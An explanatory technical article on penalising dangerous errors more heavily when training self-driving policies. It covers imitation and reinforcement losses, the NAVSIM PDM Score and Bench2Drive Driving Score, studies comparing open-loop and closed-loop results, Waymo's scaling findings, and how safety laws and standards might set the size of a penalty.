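# Penalising dangerous errors more heavily when training self-driving policies

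## How driving policies are trained and scored

A driving policy is the learned function that turns a self-driving car's sensor data and vehicle state into a planned path or control commands. Developers mostly train it by imitation learning, in which they record people driving and adjust the function until its plans lie close to what the people did. The usual measure of error is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human's. This measure does not account for the consequences of an error, so training penalises a half-metre drift towards an empty verge as heavily as a half-metre drift into a cyclist.

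An asymmetric penalty is a training loss that penalises dangerous errors more than equally large harmless ones. It targets high-risk errors, which are deviations that, whatever their size in metres, make serious harm likely, such as a collision or leaving the road. Few situations in ordinary traffic provoke these errors, so a policy can match human drivers well on average and still make them.

### What a policy receives and produces

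NAVSIM, for example, is a benchmark that uses recordings of real driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, list the policy's inputs as images from eight cameras around the car, an optional cloud of laser distance measurements (LiDAR), the car's speed and acceleration, and a command of left, straight, right or unknown. The policy gets these for the present moment and three earlier moments, half a second apart. The command comes from a map, which the policy never receives. If the route 20 metres ahead lies more than 2 metres to one side, the command is a turn.

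The policy outputs a trajectory, a planned sequence of future positions and headings. In NAVSIM, it has eight waypoints at half-second intervals, covering four seconds. Each waypoint is a triple $(x_t, y_t, \theta_t)$ of forward position, sideways position and heading, measured from where the car is now. At 36 km/h, the plan is about 40 metres long. A separate controller then works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow it.

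Some policies choose from a list of candidate trajectories instead of computing the waypoints directly. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups human trajectories into a fixed list of representative candidates. Its policy assigns a probability to each candidate, and the car follows the most probable one. A fixed list is useful for safety work because a developer can simulate every candidate in advance and give it a safety score.

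### Imitation learning

Write $(x_t, y_t)$ for the planned position at step $t$, $(\hat x_t, \hat y_t)$ for the human's position, and $T$ for the number of steps. Two losses (numbers that training tries to make small) are common. The L1 loss averages absolute differences:

$$L_{1} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(|x_t-\hat x_t| + |y_t-\hat y_t|\right)$$

The squared-error loss averages squared distances:

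$$L_{\text{sq}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[(x_t-\hat x_t)^2 + (y_t-\hat y_t)^2\right]$$

Trajectory error, the figure that researchers usually report, is the plain distance averaged over the steps:

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{(x_t-\hat x_t)^2 + (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}$$

Papers also call it L2 error or average displacement error. Despite the name "L2", it is in metres, not square metres.

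Suppose one plan runs 0.5 metres to the left of the human at all eight waypoints, while another matches the human at seven waypoints and misses by 4 metres to the left at the last. Both have an L1 loss of 0.5. Their squared-error losses are 0.25 and 2, so squared error penalises the plan with the single large miss eight times as heavily. Neither loss depends on the direction of the error, so stopping 2 metres short of where the human stopped gives the same loss as stopping 2 metres beyond, even if another car's bumper is there.

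If a policy outputs probabilities, the developer trains it to imitate human drivers by maximising $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a\mid s)]$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy assigns to the human's action $a$ in situation $s$. Researchers call this behavioural cloning.

### How a loss changes the policy

A policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step the other way:

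$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. For TransFuser, a standard imitation policy, Dauner and colleagues used an L1 loss on the trajectory, a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 96 examples. They went through the training data 100 times, which took about a day on one graphics processor. (Their optimiser, Adam, also rescales each step, but the principle is the same.)

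The loss function determines how strongly each error affects the parameter updates. With squared error, the gradient with respect to a predicted coordinate is proportional to the error, so a 4-metre error produces a gradient eight times as large as a 0.5-metre error does. With L1 loss, both errors produce gradients of the same size.

Developers often add a second term, for instance one that grows as the plan approaches an obstacle:

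$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{safety}}$$

The gradient of the sum is $\nabla L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda \nabla L_{\text{safety}}$, so $\lambda$ scales the safety term's gradient. The weight matters most when different plans minimise the two terms. Let $x$ be the plan's sideways distance in metres from the human's path, with an imitation loss of $x^2$. Let the safety term be $(1-x)^2$, which is smallest when the plan passes a parked car 1 metre wider than the human did. The total $x^2 + \lambda(1-x)^2$ is smallest at $x = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a weight of 1 gives 0.5 metres and a weight of 9 gives 0.9 metres. Doubling the weights on both terms leaves this $x$ unchanged because it depends only on their ratio.

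Giving a loss term a large weight doesn't help if the term has no gradient. For example, a term that equals 1 if the plan hits something and 0 otherwise has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere, because shifting the plan by a millimetre almost never changes the term's value. Two ways around this are to replace the yes-or-no term with a smooth one, such as a distance, or to use reinforcement learning.

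### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward for what happens. At step $t$ the situation is $s_t$, the policy takes action $a_t$, and the simulator returns a reward $R(s_t,a_t)$, which is negative when it works as a penalty. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

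The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. A crash 20 steps from now with a reward of −10 contributes −8.2 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only −1.2 if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

The reward does not have to be differentiable. Roughly, the algorithm tries actions and makes those with better returns more probable. Many algorithms also train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the return that follows an action, and adjust the policy towards actions with high estimates.

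The expected return is an average over everything that might happen, so the rarer a crash is, the less its penalty counts. If the −8.2 above occurs in one run out of a thousand, it lowers the expected return by 0.0082. A policy that gains 0.01 in every run by driving a little more boldly would still have a higher expected return. The crash penalty therefore has to be large enough to make up for the rarity of the crash.

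A single training objective can combine imitation and reward. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo added an imitation term, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a\mid s)]$, to the expected return. A larger $\lambda$ gives imitation more weight relative to the reward. They intended recorded human driving to guide the policy in familiar situations and the reward to guide it where human examples are scarce.

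### Open-loop, non-reactive and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores a planned trajectory against a recording, without feeding the policy's actions back into its next inputs. The test takes little compute and is repeatable, but it always starts the policy from a position that a human driver reached, so the policy never has to recover from its own drift.

In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change the situation it faces next. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the next camera image shows the kerb closer, and the policy's next action can correct the drift or make it worse. Small errors can build up this way, which is one reason trajectory error predicts driving quality poorly.

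NAVSIM is a compromise between the two. The policy plans once, from a real recording, and a simulator moves the car along that plan for four seconds while all other road users repeat what they did in the recording. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls this non-reactive simulation. It can detect a collision with a recorded car, which measuring the distance from the human's path cannot do, but the policy cannot revise its plan.

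A simulation can give the policy new inputs as it drives without making other traffic react to it. Lu and colleagues, for example, let their policy respond at every step while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

### NAVSIM and the PDM Score

NAVSIM draws on 120 hours of recorded driving, most of it too easy to be informative. Across the full dataset, a baseline car that holds its speed and heading scores 79%, while human drivers score 91%. The benchmark's developers therefore removed scenes in which this baseline scored above 80%. They also removed scenes in which the human scored below 80%, often because of annotation errors. In the remaining scenes, the baseline scored 22% and the humans 95%. The training set, navtrain, has about 103,000 samples, and the test set, navtest, has about 12,000.

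The benchmark's score is the PDM Score (PDMS), named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner. It has five components.

| Component | Value for one scene |
|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 1 with no at-fault collision; 0.5 after one with a static object such as a traffic cone; 0 otherwise |
| Drivable-area compliance (DAC) | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas; 1 otherwise |
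| Time-to-collision (TTC) | 1 if the car, projected forward at constant speed and heading, always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision; 0 otherwise |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance gained along the route, as a fraction (0 to 1) of what the rule-based planner estimates to be safely achievable |
| Comfort (C) | 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within limits taken from human driving; 0 otherwise |

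A collision is "at fault" if the policy's car hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or is in a side collision while in an intersection or straddling lanes. Other collisions are excluded because replayed traffic cannot brake to avoid the car. If the car slows down and a recorded car hits it from behind, the collision doesn't show whether the policy drove well.

The components combine as

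$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

If a plan has an EP of 0.8 and every other subscore is 1, its score is $(4+5+2)/12 = 0.917$. If the same plan causes an at-fault collision with another vehicle, NC becomes 0 and so does the score. Hitting a traffic cone instead would halve the original score to 0.458. A near miss that fails only the TTC check gives 0.5.

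The PDMS is strongly asymmetric within a scene, but the benchmark figure is an average over scenes, which reduces the asymmetry. A policy that crashes in one scene out of a hundred and scores 0.917 in the rest averages 0.908. It would lose as much if its EP fell from 0.8 to 0.778 in every scene.

Papers usually multiply the score by 100. In the results that Shang and colleagues compiled, human drivers score 94.8, losing points almost entirely on progress. UniAD, a camera-based imitation policy, scores 83.4, and a simple network that receives only the car's own state scores 65.6. UniAD avoids at-fault collisions in nearly all scenes (an NC of 97.8) but is less reliable at staying on the drivable area (a DAC of 91.9).

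*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced NAVSIM v2. Its Extended PDM Score adds two penalties that multiply the score, one for driving against traffic and one for running red lights. It also adds lane keeping and another comfort check to the weighted average. A violation doesn't count if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, for instance by crossing into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. Other vehicles now react to the car, but pedestrians still follow their recorded paths.

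NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage, in which the policy plans again from artificial camera views, rendered in advance from positions the car might have reached after four seconds. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores, and the second stage gives the most weight to views close to the first plan's endpoint. With the settings that *CodeWAM* (2026) reports for the released scoring code, a view half a metre from the endpoint gets 29% of the weight of one exactly on it, and a view a metre away gets less than 1%.

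### Bench2Drive and the Driving Score

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated towns. It provides 2 million training frames from 10,000 short clips. A reinforcement-learning policy drives the car in these clips, so policies trained by imitation learn to copy a program. The test has 220 routes of about 150 metres each, five for each of 44 situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

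The Driving Score for a route is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor for every infraction:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_{j} p_{i,j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of routes, $\text{RC}_i$ is the completion of route $i$, and $p_{i,j}$ is the factor for its $j$-th infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.65 for hitting anything else. It is 0.70 for running a red light, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle or taking more than four minutes to get through a situation. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the CARLA Leaderboard rules that Bench2Drive builds on, also sets a factor of 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 with no infractions, 63 if it runs one red light and 44.1 if it runs two. Bench2Drive also reports a Success Rate,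 the share of routes that the car finishes in time with no infractions.

A pedestrian collision therefore halves a route's Driving Score, whereas a comparable collision in NAVSIM would reduce the scene's score to zero. Multiplying the factors can also reward a car for stopping early on a long route. If a car hits one vehicle in every tenth of a route, its score is 6 after the first tenth, 7.2 after the second and 0.6 at the end. The CARLA Leaderboard organisers saw this kind of strategy and changed the formula. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the penalty at $1/(1+\sum_j c_j n_j)$, where $n_j$ counts infractions of type $j$ and the coefficient $c_j$ is 0.7 for a vehicle collision. The same car would then score 8.3 after two tenths and 12.5 at the end. Bench2Drive keeps the multiplied factors, but penalties have less chance to accumulate on its short routes.

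Results can be hard to compare because protocols treat slow driving differently. One protocol multiplies the score by 0.70 for driving too slowly, while the protocol now standard for Bench2Drive reports speed separately and allows more time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second.

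## Why a small trajectory error can still be dangerous

Average trajectory error has three faults as a measure of safety, and fixing one does not fix the others. It does not account for the direction of an error or for how close the car is to something it could hit, and dangerous scenes barely affect the average if they are rare.

### Direction

Suppose a human driver stops 2 metres behind a stationary car. One plan would stop 3 metres further forward than the human did, which means hitting the car, and another would stop 3 metres further back. If the deviation grows evenly over the eight waypoints, from 0.375 metres to 3 metres, both plans have a trajectory error of 1.69 metres.

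The early plan leaves a gap of 5 metres. The late plan ends 1 metre beyond the other car's bumper, so the car crashes. If it brakes steadily at 3 m/s², it is still moving at about 9 km/h on contact. Stopping early can inconvenience the traffic behind, but the loss should not treat the two plans as equally bad. Shang and colleagues give this fault and the next one as their reasons for developing DriveDPO.

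### Boundaries

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so a trajectory error of 0.3 metres to either side keeps it in the lane. If the human driver was 0.2 metres from a kerb, the same error towards the kerb makes the car hit it.

Squared error can even rank a dangerous plan above a harmless one. A drift of 0.6 metres in the middle of the lane is harmless, but its squared error is four times that of the drift into the kerb. Training on squared error would therefore favour the plan that hits the kerb.

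A slightly larger trajectory error can cause a collision if it exceeds the vehicle's clearance. With 0.2 metres of clearance, a drift of 0.19 metres is a near miss and a drift of 0.21 metres is a collision, although the two errors differ by only 2 centimetres.

### Rarity

Suppose that one dangerous scene in 10,000 has a squared error of 9 m², while the others average 0.100 m². Eliminating the dangerous scene's error lowers the mean by 9/10,000, or 0.0009 m². Reducing the average for the other scenes from 0.100 to 0.099 m² lowers the mean more, by 0.0010 m², even though it changes the typical deviation by less than 2 millimetres.

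Squared error at least makes the dangerous scene count 90 times as much as a routine one. If the loss averages unsquared distances instead, it counts only about ten times as much.

This fault comes from averaging, so it remains even if the measure within each scene is perfect. Ordinary recordings make it worse because they contain so much easy driving. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 75% of scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used dataset of recorded driving, involve trivial straight driving.

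### Early findings on nuScenes and nuPlan

A policy can have a low trajectory error on nuScenes without using any perception of the road. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a simple method of this kind in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, and its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of perception-based methods. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that policies given the car's own speed relied mainly on it, because the driving in nuScenes is so simple. They proposed an extra metric that checks whether the planned trajectory stays on the road.

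Part of the problem is the test data. On Bench2Drive, the method without perception completed none of the routes successfully, but its L2 error was also very large, at 3.64 metres, so trajectory error did expose the lack of perception on harder scenes. Published errors are also not always comparable. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out that the official code for three policies, UniAD, ST-P3 and VAD, follows different protocols for calculating L2 error and collision rate.

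Results on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, were more striking. nuPlan gives each planner an open-loop score, based on its distance from the human's path over eight seconds, and a closed-loop score from 15-second simulations. Both run from 0 to 100. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared two simple planners:

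- PDM-Open, a small neural network that receives the centreline of the route and the car's recent motion but no information about other road users, scored 86 open-loop and 54 closed-loop.
- The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written rule for following a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead, scored 38 open-loop and 77 closed-loop.

In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human, so its open-loop score was low, but it stayed safely on the road, so its closed-loop score was high. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but its small errors built up until it left the road.

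An open-loop score can be a poor measure of how well a planner drives. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92 closed-loop but only 42 open-loop. Adding a learned correction to its waypoints more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller ignores, doubled the open-loop score to 84 and left the closed-loop score at 92.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's own paper, notes that the simulated traffic also follows a version of IDM, which may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. This cannot explain the whole gap, because IDM also beat PDM-Open by 76 to 50 when the other traffic replayed its recorded movements. Rules still do well in dangerous situations. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a comparison on 28 kinds of events in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%.

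The mismatch can also appear within one policy. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, ran a policy called VaVAM in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets. In runs that ended in a collision, its plans had a median distance of 1.2 metres from the human's path. In completed runs, the median was 2.0 metres. (Crashed runs may simply have had less time to drift away from the human's path.)

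Zhang and colleagues then smoothed each plan while keeping its endpoint fixed. This changed VaVAM's trajectory error by only 3 centimetres but raised its closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6. UniAD's error rose by 3 centimetres, yet its score improved from 27.8 to 37.3. Some closed-loop failures therefore come from jerky plans that the controller cannot follow well, and a penalty for dangerous errors would not necessarily fix those.

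### NAVSIM scores and closed-loop driving

If trajectory error is a poor predictor of how well a policy drives because it ignores the surroundings, a score that checks for collisions and road edges should be a better predictor. Wang and colleagues, at Bosch, tested this by collecting published results for policies that other teams had run on Bench2Drive. They used Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 if two measures rank the policies in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated.

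The reported correlation between L2 error and the Driving Score was $\rho = -0.36$ across seven policies ($p = 0.43$). UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest Driving Score. Hydra-NeXt had the highest Driving Score, with an error of 0.92 metres.

The correlation of −0.36 has the sign one would hope for, with lower error going with better driving, but it is too weak to distinguish from chance. Recalculating it from the study's printed table gives only −0.14. A larger table from Guo and colleagues, with eleven entries, gives −0.26.

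Trajectory error may still be useful. With seven policies, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.36 runs from −0.88 to 0.55, which includes fairly strong relationships in the useful direction.

The PDMS did much better, with $\rho = 0.90$ across eight policies ($p = 0.002$):

| Policy | No at-fault collision | Drivable-area compliance | Progress | PDMS | Bench2Drive Driving Score |
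|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

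Among the components, progress predicted the Driving Score best ($\rho = 0.83$), followed by drivable-area compliance (0.71), time-to-collision (0.59) and collision compliance (0.45).

SafeDrive had the best results for collisions, drivable area and time-to-collision, but it fell from third on PDMS to fifth on the Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for slow driving and timeouts in Bench2Drive.

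That explanation is doubtful. SafeDrive's progress score was the third-highest of the eight, above those of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both overtook it. The protocol for these Driving Scores also reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. Timeouts could still have lowered SafeDrive's score, but the study is correlational and cannot show whether they did.

The low correlation for collision compliance is also unreliable. The eight policies' compliance scores vary little, from 97.8 to 99.5, and dropping SafeDrive alone raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.67. Approximate 95% intervals for the correlations run from −0.4 to 0.9 for collision compliance and from 0.3 to nearly 1 for progress. Eight policies are too few to show that progress is the better predictor.

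Progress can predict a policy's Driving Score without predicting its safety. The score rewards finishing the route, and a collision with a vehicle removes only 40% of a route's score, so a policy that makes good progress and occasionally crashes can outscore a safer policy that gets stuck.

The data also come from mixed sources, and the policies differ in their neural networks, sensors and training data. Most of the Driving Scores come from single runs, although the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs. The L2 and PDMS comparisons share only three policies and use different Bench2Drive protocols, so −0.36 and 0.90 are not directly comparable.

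A policy with a high PDMS can still fail often in another simulator. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested policies in AlpaSim, which renders reconstructed real scenes as the car drives through them. DrivoR had the highest PDMS, 93.7, but scored zero in 217 of 433 AlpaSim scenes because it crashed, left the road or strayed from the route. Gao and colleagues' own policy had a lower PDMS, 88.5, but scored zero in only about 35 scenes.

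Across the six policies with both scores, the rank correlation is −0.6. Much of this is probably because the two best performers had trained on scenes in AlpaSim. Without those two, the correlation is −0.2, but that leaves only four policies.

### Checkpoints of a single policy

Comparing versions of one policy removes many of these differences. Guo and colleagues took 20 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of their policy, iPad, and compared their open-loop scores with their closed-loop results on Bench2Drive. The progress score and an overall score modelled on the PDMS correlated positively with closed-loop results. The collision and time-to-collision scores correlated negatively, so checkpoints that passed more of the open-loop collision checks tended to drive worse in closed loop.

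Guo and colleagues suggest that the difference in traffic is responsible. Their open-loop check replays the recorded movements of other road users, while Bench2Drive's traffic reacts to the self-driving car. For example, a plan to merge in front of another car may fail the check because the recorded car does not slow down, even though a reactive car would make room.

L2 error also correlated negatively with driving performance, but this is desirable for an error metric, since it means checkpoints closer to the demonstrated path drove better.

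The result deserves some caution because the checkpoints come from only two variants of one design, so they are not independent, and several measures may have changed together as training went on. The closed-loop measures were the Driving Score and Success Rate, not the number of crashes. Still, the result suggests that if a penalty uses an unrealistic collision check, training a policy to pass that check may not make the policy safer.

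### Unequal gains from an unweighted reward

*Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath, 2026) provides evidence that training for a good average can harm performance in dangerous cases. The study used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-4-12B, a model that processes images and text, to answer multiple-choice questions about traffic scenes. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1 point, with small adjustments for formatting. The reward was the same whether a question concerned routine driving or a hazard.

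Overall accuracy on 5,519 test questions rose from 73.78% to 75.43%. Correct answers rose from 459 to 500 out of 691 in routine perception and prediction, but fell from 542 to 530 out of 659 in safety-critical prediction, which includes anticipating whether a pedestrian will cross. Rickesh and colleagues conclude that an unweighted reward can improve results on routine questions while reducing accuracy on rare hazards.

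A change of 12 answers is weak evidence for this. Overall, 339 answers changed between right and wrong. At that rate, about 40 would change in a category of 659 questions, and if each change were equally likely to go either way, a net shift of about 6 would be typical. A shift of 12 is a little under two standard deviations from zero, and one shift of that size among 13 categories is not very surprising. All the questions also come from just 54 scenes, which makes chance variation larger.

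The other four safety-critical categories improved, so the total for all five rose from 1,452 to 1,469 correct answers. These results also come from only one training run.

Rickesh and colleagues propose a larger reward for correct answers to safety-critical questions, but they did not test this. The larger reward might have little effect with their training method, which samples eight answers to each question and learns from the differences in reward between them. By the end of training, all eight answers to a question typically earned the same reward. If all eight are wrong, increasing the reward for a correct answer creates no difference to learn from.

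How well a model answers questions is also an imperfect guide to how well it drives. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested both abilities in 15 models that process images and text. Closed-loop driving performance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with performance on questions about perceiving the current scene, but only 0.42 with performance on questions about what would happen next.

### Waymo's scaling study

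The strongest evidence for ordinary imitation comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of one design, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. As training compute increased, the imitation loss and the average distance from the recorded paths both fell.

Closed-loop failures fell too. For these tests, Baniodeh and colleagues fine-tuned the models to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulations, with a mixture of replayed and reactive traffic. They also adjusted each policy so that all were about equally assertive. Without this step, a timid model might have seemed safer just because it moved less. The number of failures, $\eta$, followed

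$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K$$

where $C$ is the computing power used for training, $b$ is negative, and $K$ is the number of failures that would remain however much computing power was added.

This does not necessarily contradict the nuPlan findings, which came from comparing planners built in very different ways. Waymo changed only the scale of one design. Within a design, a lower loss may well mean better driving, even if comparing losses is a poor way to tell which of two designs is safer.

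Smaller studies have similar findings. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that collision and off-road rates in closed-loop simulation fell as the amount of training data grew, although the gains from imitation levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) finds that, for one policy design, closed-loop success tracked errors in position more closely than errors in steering, throttle and braking.

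Waymo's failure count, however, includes more than collisions. A run also failed if the policy made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Two of the three conditions therefore measure how well the policy imitates the human, so we should expect some link with the imitation loss. The published curve does not show collisions separately, and they could have fallen more slowly than the total. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the result as a sign that more data and computing power can improve driving on real roads, but Waymo ran the closed-loop tests in simulation.

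### What this leaves of the case for special penalties

If a policy copied a careful human perfectly, the three faults would not matter, because there would be no errors to weigh. A developer can use more data and computing power to reduce the errors that remain after training, and can also use an asymmetric penalty to change which errors the policy is most likely to make.

Given Waymo's results, it is not enough to show that a penalty reduces crashes in a small policy trained on a modest dataset, because more data might have achieved the same reduction. The useful test is to train the same policy with and without the penalty, ideally at several scales, and see whether the benefit shrinks as imitation improves. The correlation studies don't test this, because none of them varies the penalty while holding the rest of the training constant.

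The case for penalising dangerous errors more heavily is strongest where extra data helps least, such as with rare hazards, since most additional recordings show routine driving. Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that uninteresting behaviour, such as driving straight, dominates their training data, and they ask whether sampling harder situations more often would let models learn from fewer examples.

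The three faults also need different remedies. To correct for direction and boundaries, the loss must depend on what is around the car. To correct for rarity, training must give dangerous scenes more weight or show them to the policy more often. A collision term added to an ordinary average can make up for rarity only if it is large, because a scene that occurs once in 10,000 has a weight of one ten-thousandth in that average.

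## From safety expectations to the size of a penalty

A developer who decides to penalise dangerous errors more heavily still has to choose how much more. Laws and safety standards mostly use words, not numbers, to describe how safely a self-driving car should drive. To turn those words into a number, the developer has to decide how bad each kind of harm is compared with the others, and how much harm a kilometre of useful driving can justify.

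### Expected harm

The usual starting point is expected harm, the probability of each bad outcome times its severity, added up over the outcomes:

$$H = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

Suppose one plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scraping a parked car, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. If the scrape has a severity of 1 and the death a severity of 10,000, the expected harms are 0.001 and 0.1, so the second plan is 100 times worse even though its accident is 100 times less likely. If the death instead had a severity of 100, the two plans would be equally bad. Which plan the policy learns to prefer therefore depends on the severity scale.

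Vehicle safety standards rank severity but don't measure it. ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, has four classes:

| Class | Harm |
|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries |
| S1 | Light or moderate injuries |
| S2 | Severe or life-threatening injuries, survival probable |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries |

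Engineers combine the severity class with ratings for how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it, and the result determines how rigorous their work has to be. The classes only need to be ranked for this purpose, but a training loss needs ratios between them, and the classes don't specify whether S3 is 10 times or 10,000 times as bad as S1.

The benchmarks are no better as a source of ratios, because Bench2Drive and NAVSIM penalise collisions equally at any speed. A developer could use the energy of the impact instead, which is 36 times as large at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h, but the same impact usually harms a cyclist far more than the people in the car.

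### What laws and standards ask for

Britain has the most explicit standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes only matching such drivers. The department argues that this standard is already above average, because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers. It rejects a higher standard partly because nobody has defined a measurable one, and partly because it would delay the safety benefits of self-driving cars.

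The draft describes careful driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade association techUK welcomes the use of behaviours instead of numerical targets. The consultation has closed, and the final text needs Parliament's approval. A list of behaviours can help a developer decide which errors to penalise, but it doesn't specify how large each penalty should be.

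New United Nations rules use almost the same phrase, "competent and careful". A UN forum adopted them in June 2026 in separate votes under two treaties (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), but they are not yet in force. Members of the older treaty must recognise each other's approvals. The UN notified them of the draft rules on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and the rules will take effect under that treaty after six months unless more than a fifth of its members object.

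GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the phrase. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, either by comparing the car with a model of a driver or by assessing the car's behaviours. The guidance favours neither approach, so two manufacturers could apply the same rule and get different numbers.

The UN rules also require manufacturers to show that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, have a similar requirement covering occupants and other road users. This test is even harder to turn into a number. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that regulators usually apply it through recalls, which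 need an identifiable defect. A car that crashes more than others for no identifiable reason would pass.

The United States has no uniform way to assess the safety of automated driving, according to the Office of Management and Budget's agenda of planned regulations. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, plans to define "behavioral competencies" with objective tests. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reports that officials want to finish before President Trump's current term ends. The agency was still at the workshop stage in late 2026, with one workshop on automated driving listed for 1–2 December in Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

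The US voted for the UN rules under the second treaty. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that even a country that votes for such rules can decline to adopt them if it explains why in writing.

### Waymo's reference driver

One way to make "careful and competent" computable is to model such a driver and put the model in the same situation as the car. Waymo and researchers at TU Delft have published such a model, which Waymo calls ReD, for Reference Driver. It draws on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to keep surprise low.

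ReD predicts what other road users will do and updates its predictions as the scene develops. When events depart from those predictions, surprise accumulates, and the model selects braking, swerving or both. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, estimated only the moment at which an unimpaired driver watching the road would react. ReD also models the choice of manoeuvre and can take precautions before a conflict begins. Waymo expects that ReD could run on thousands of scenarios because it needs no human annotation.

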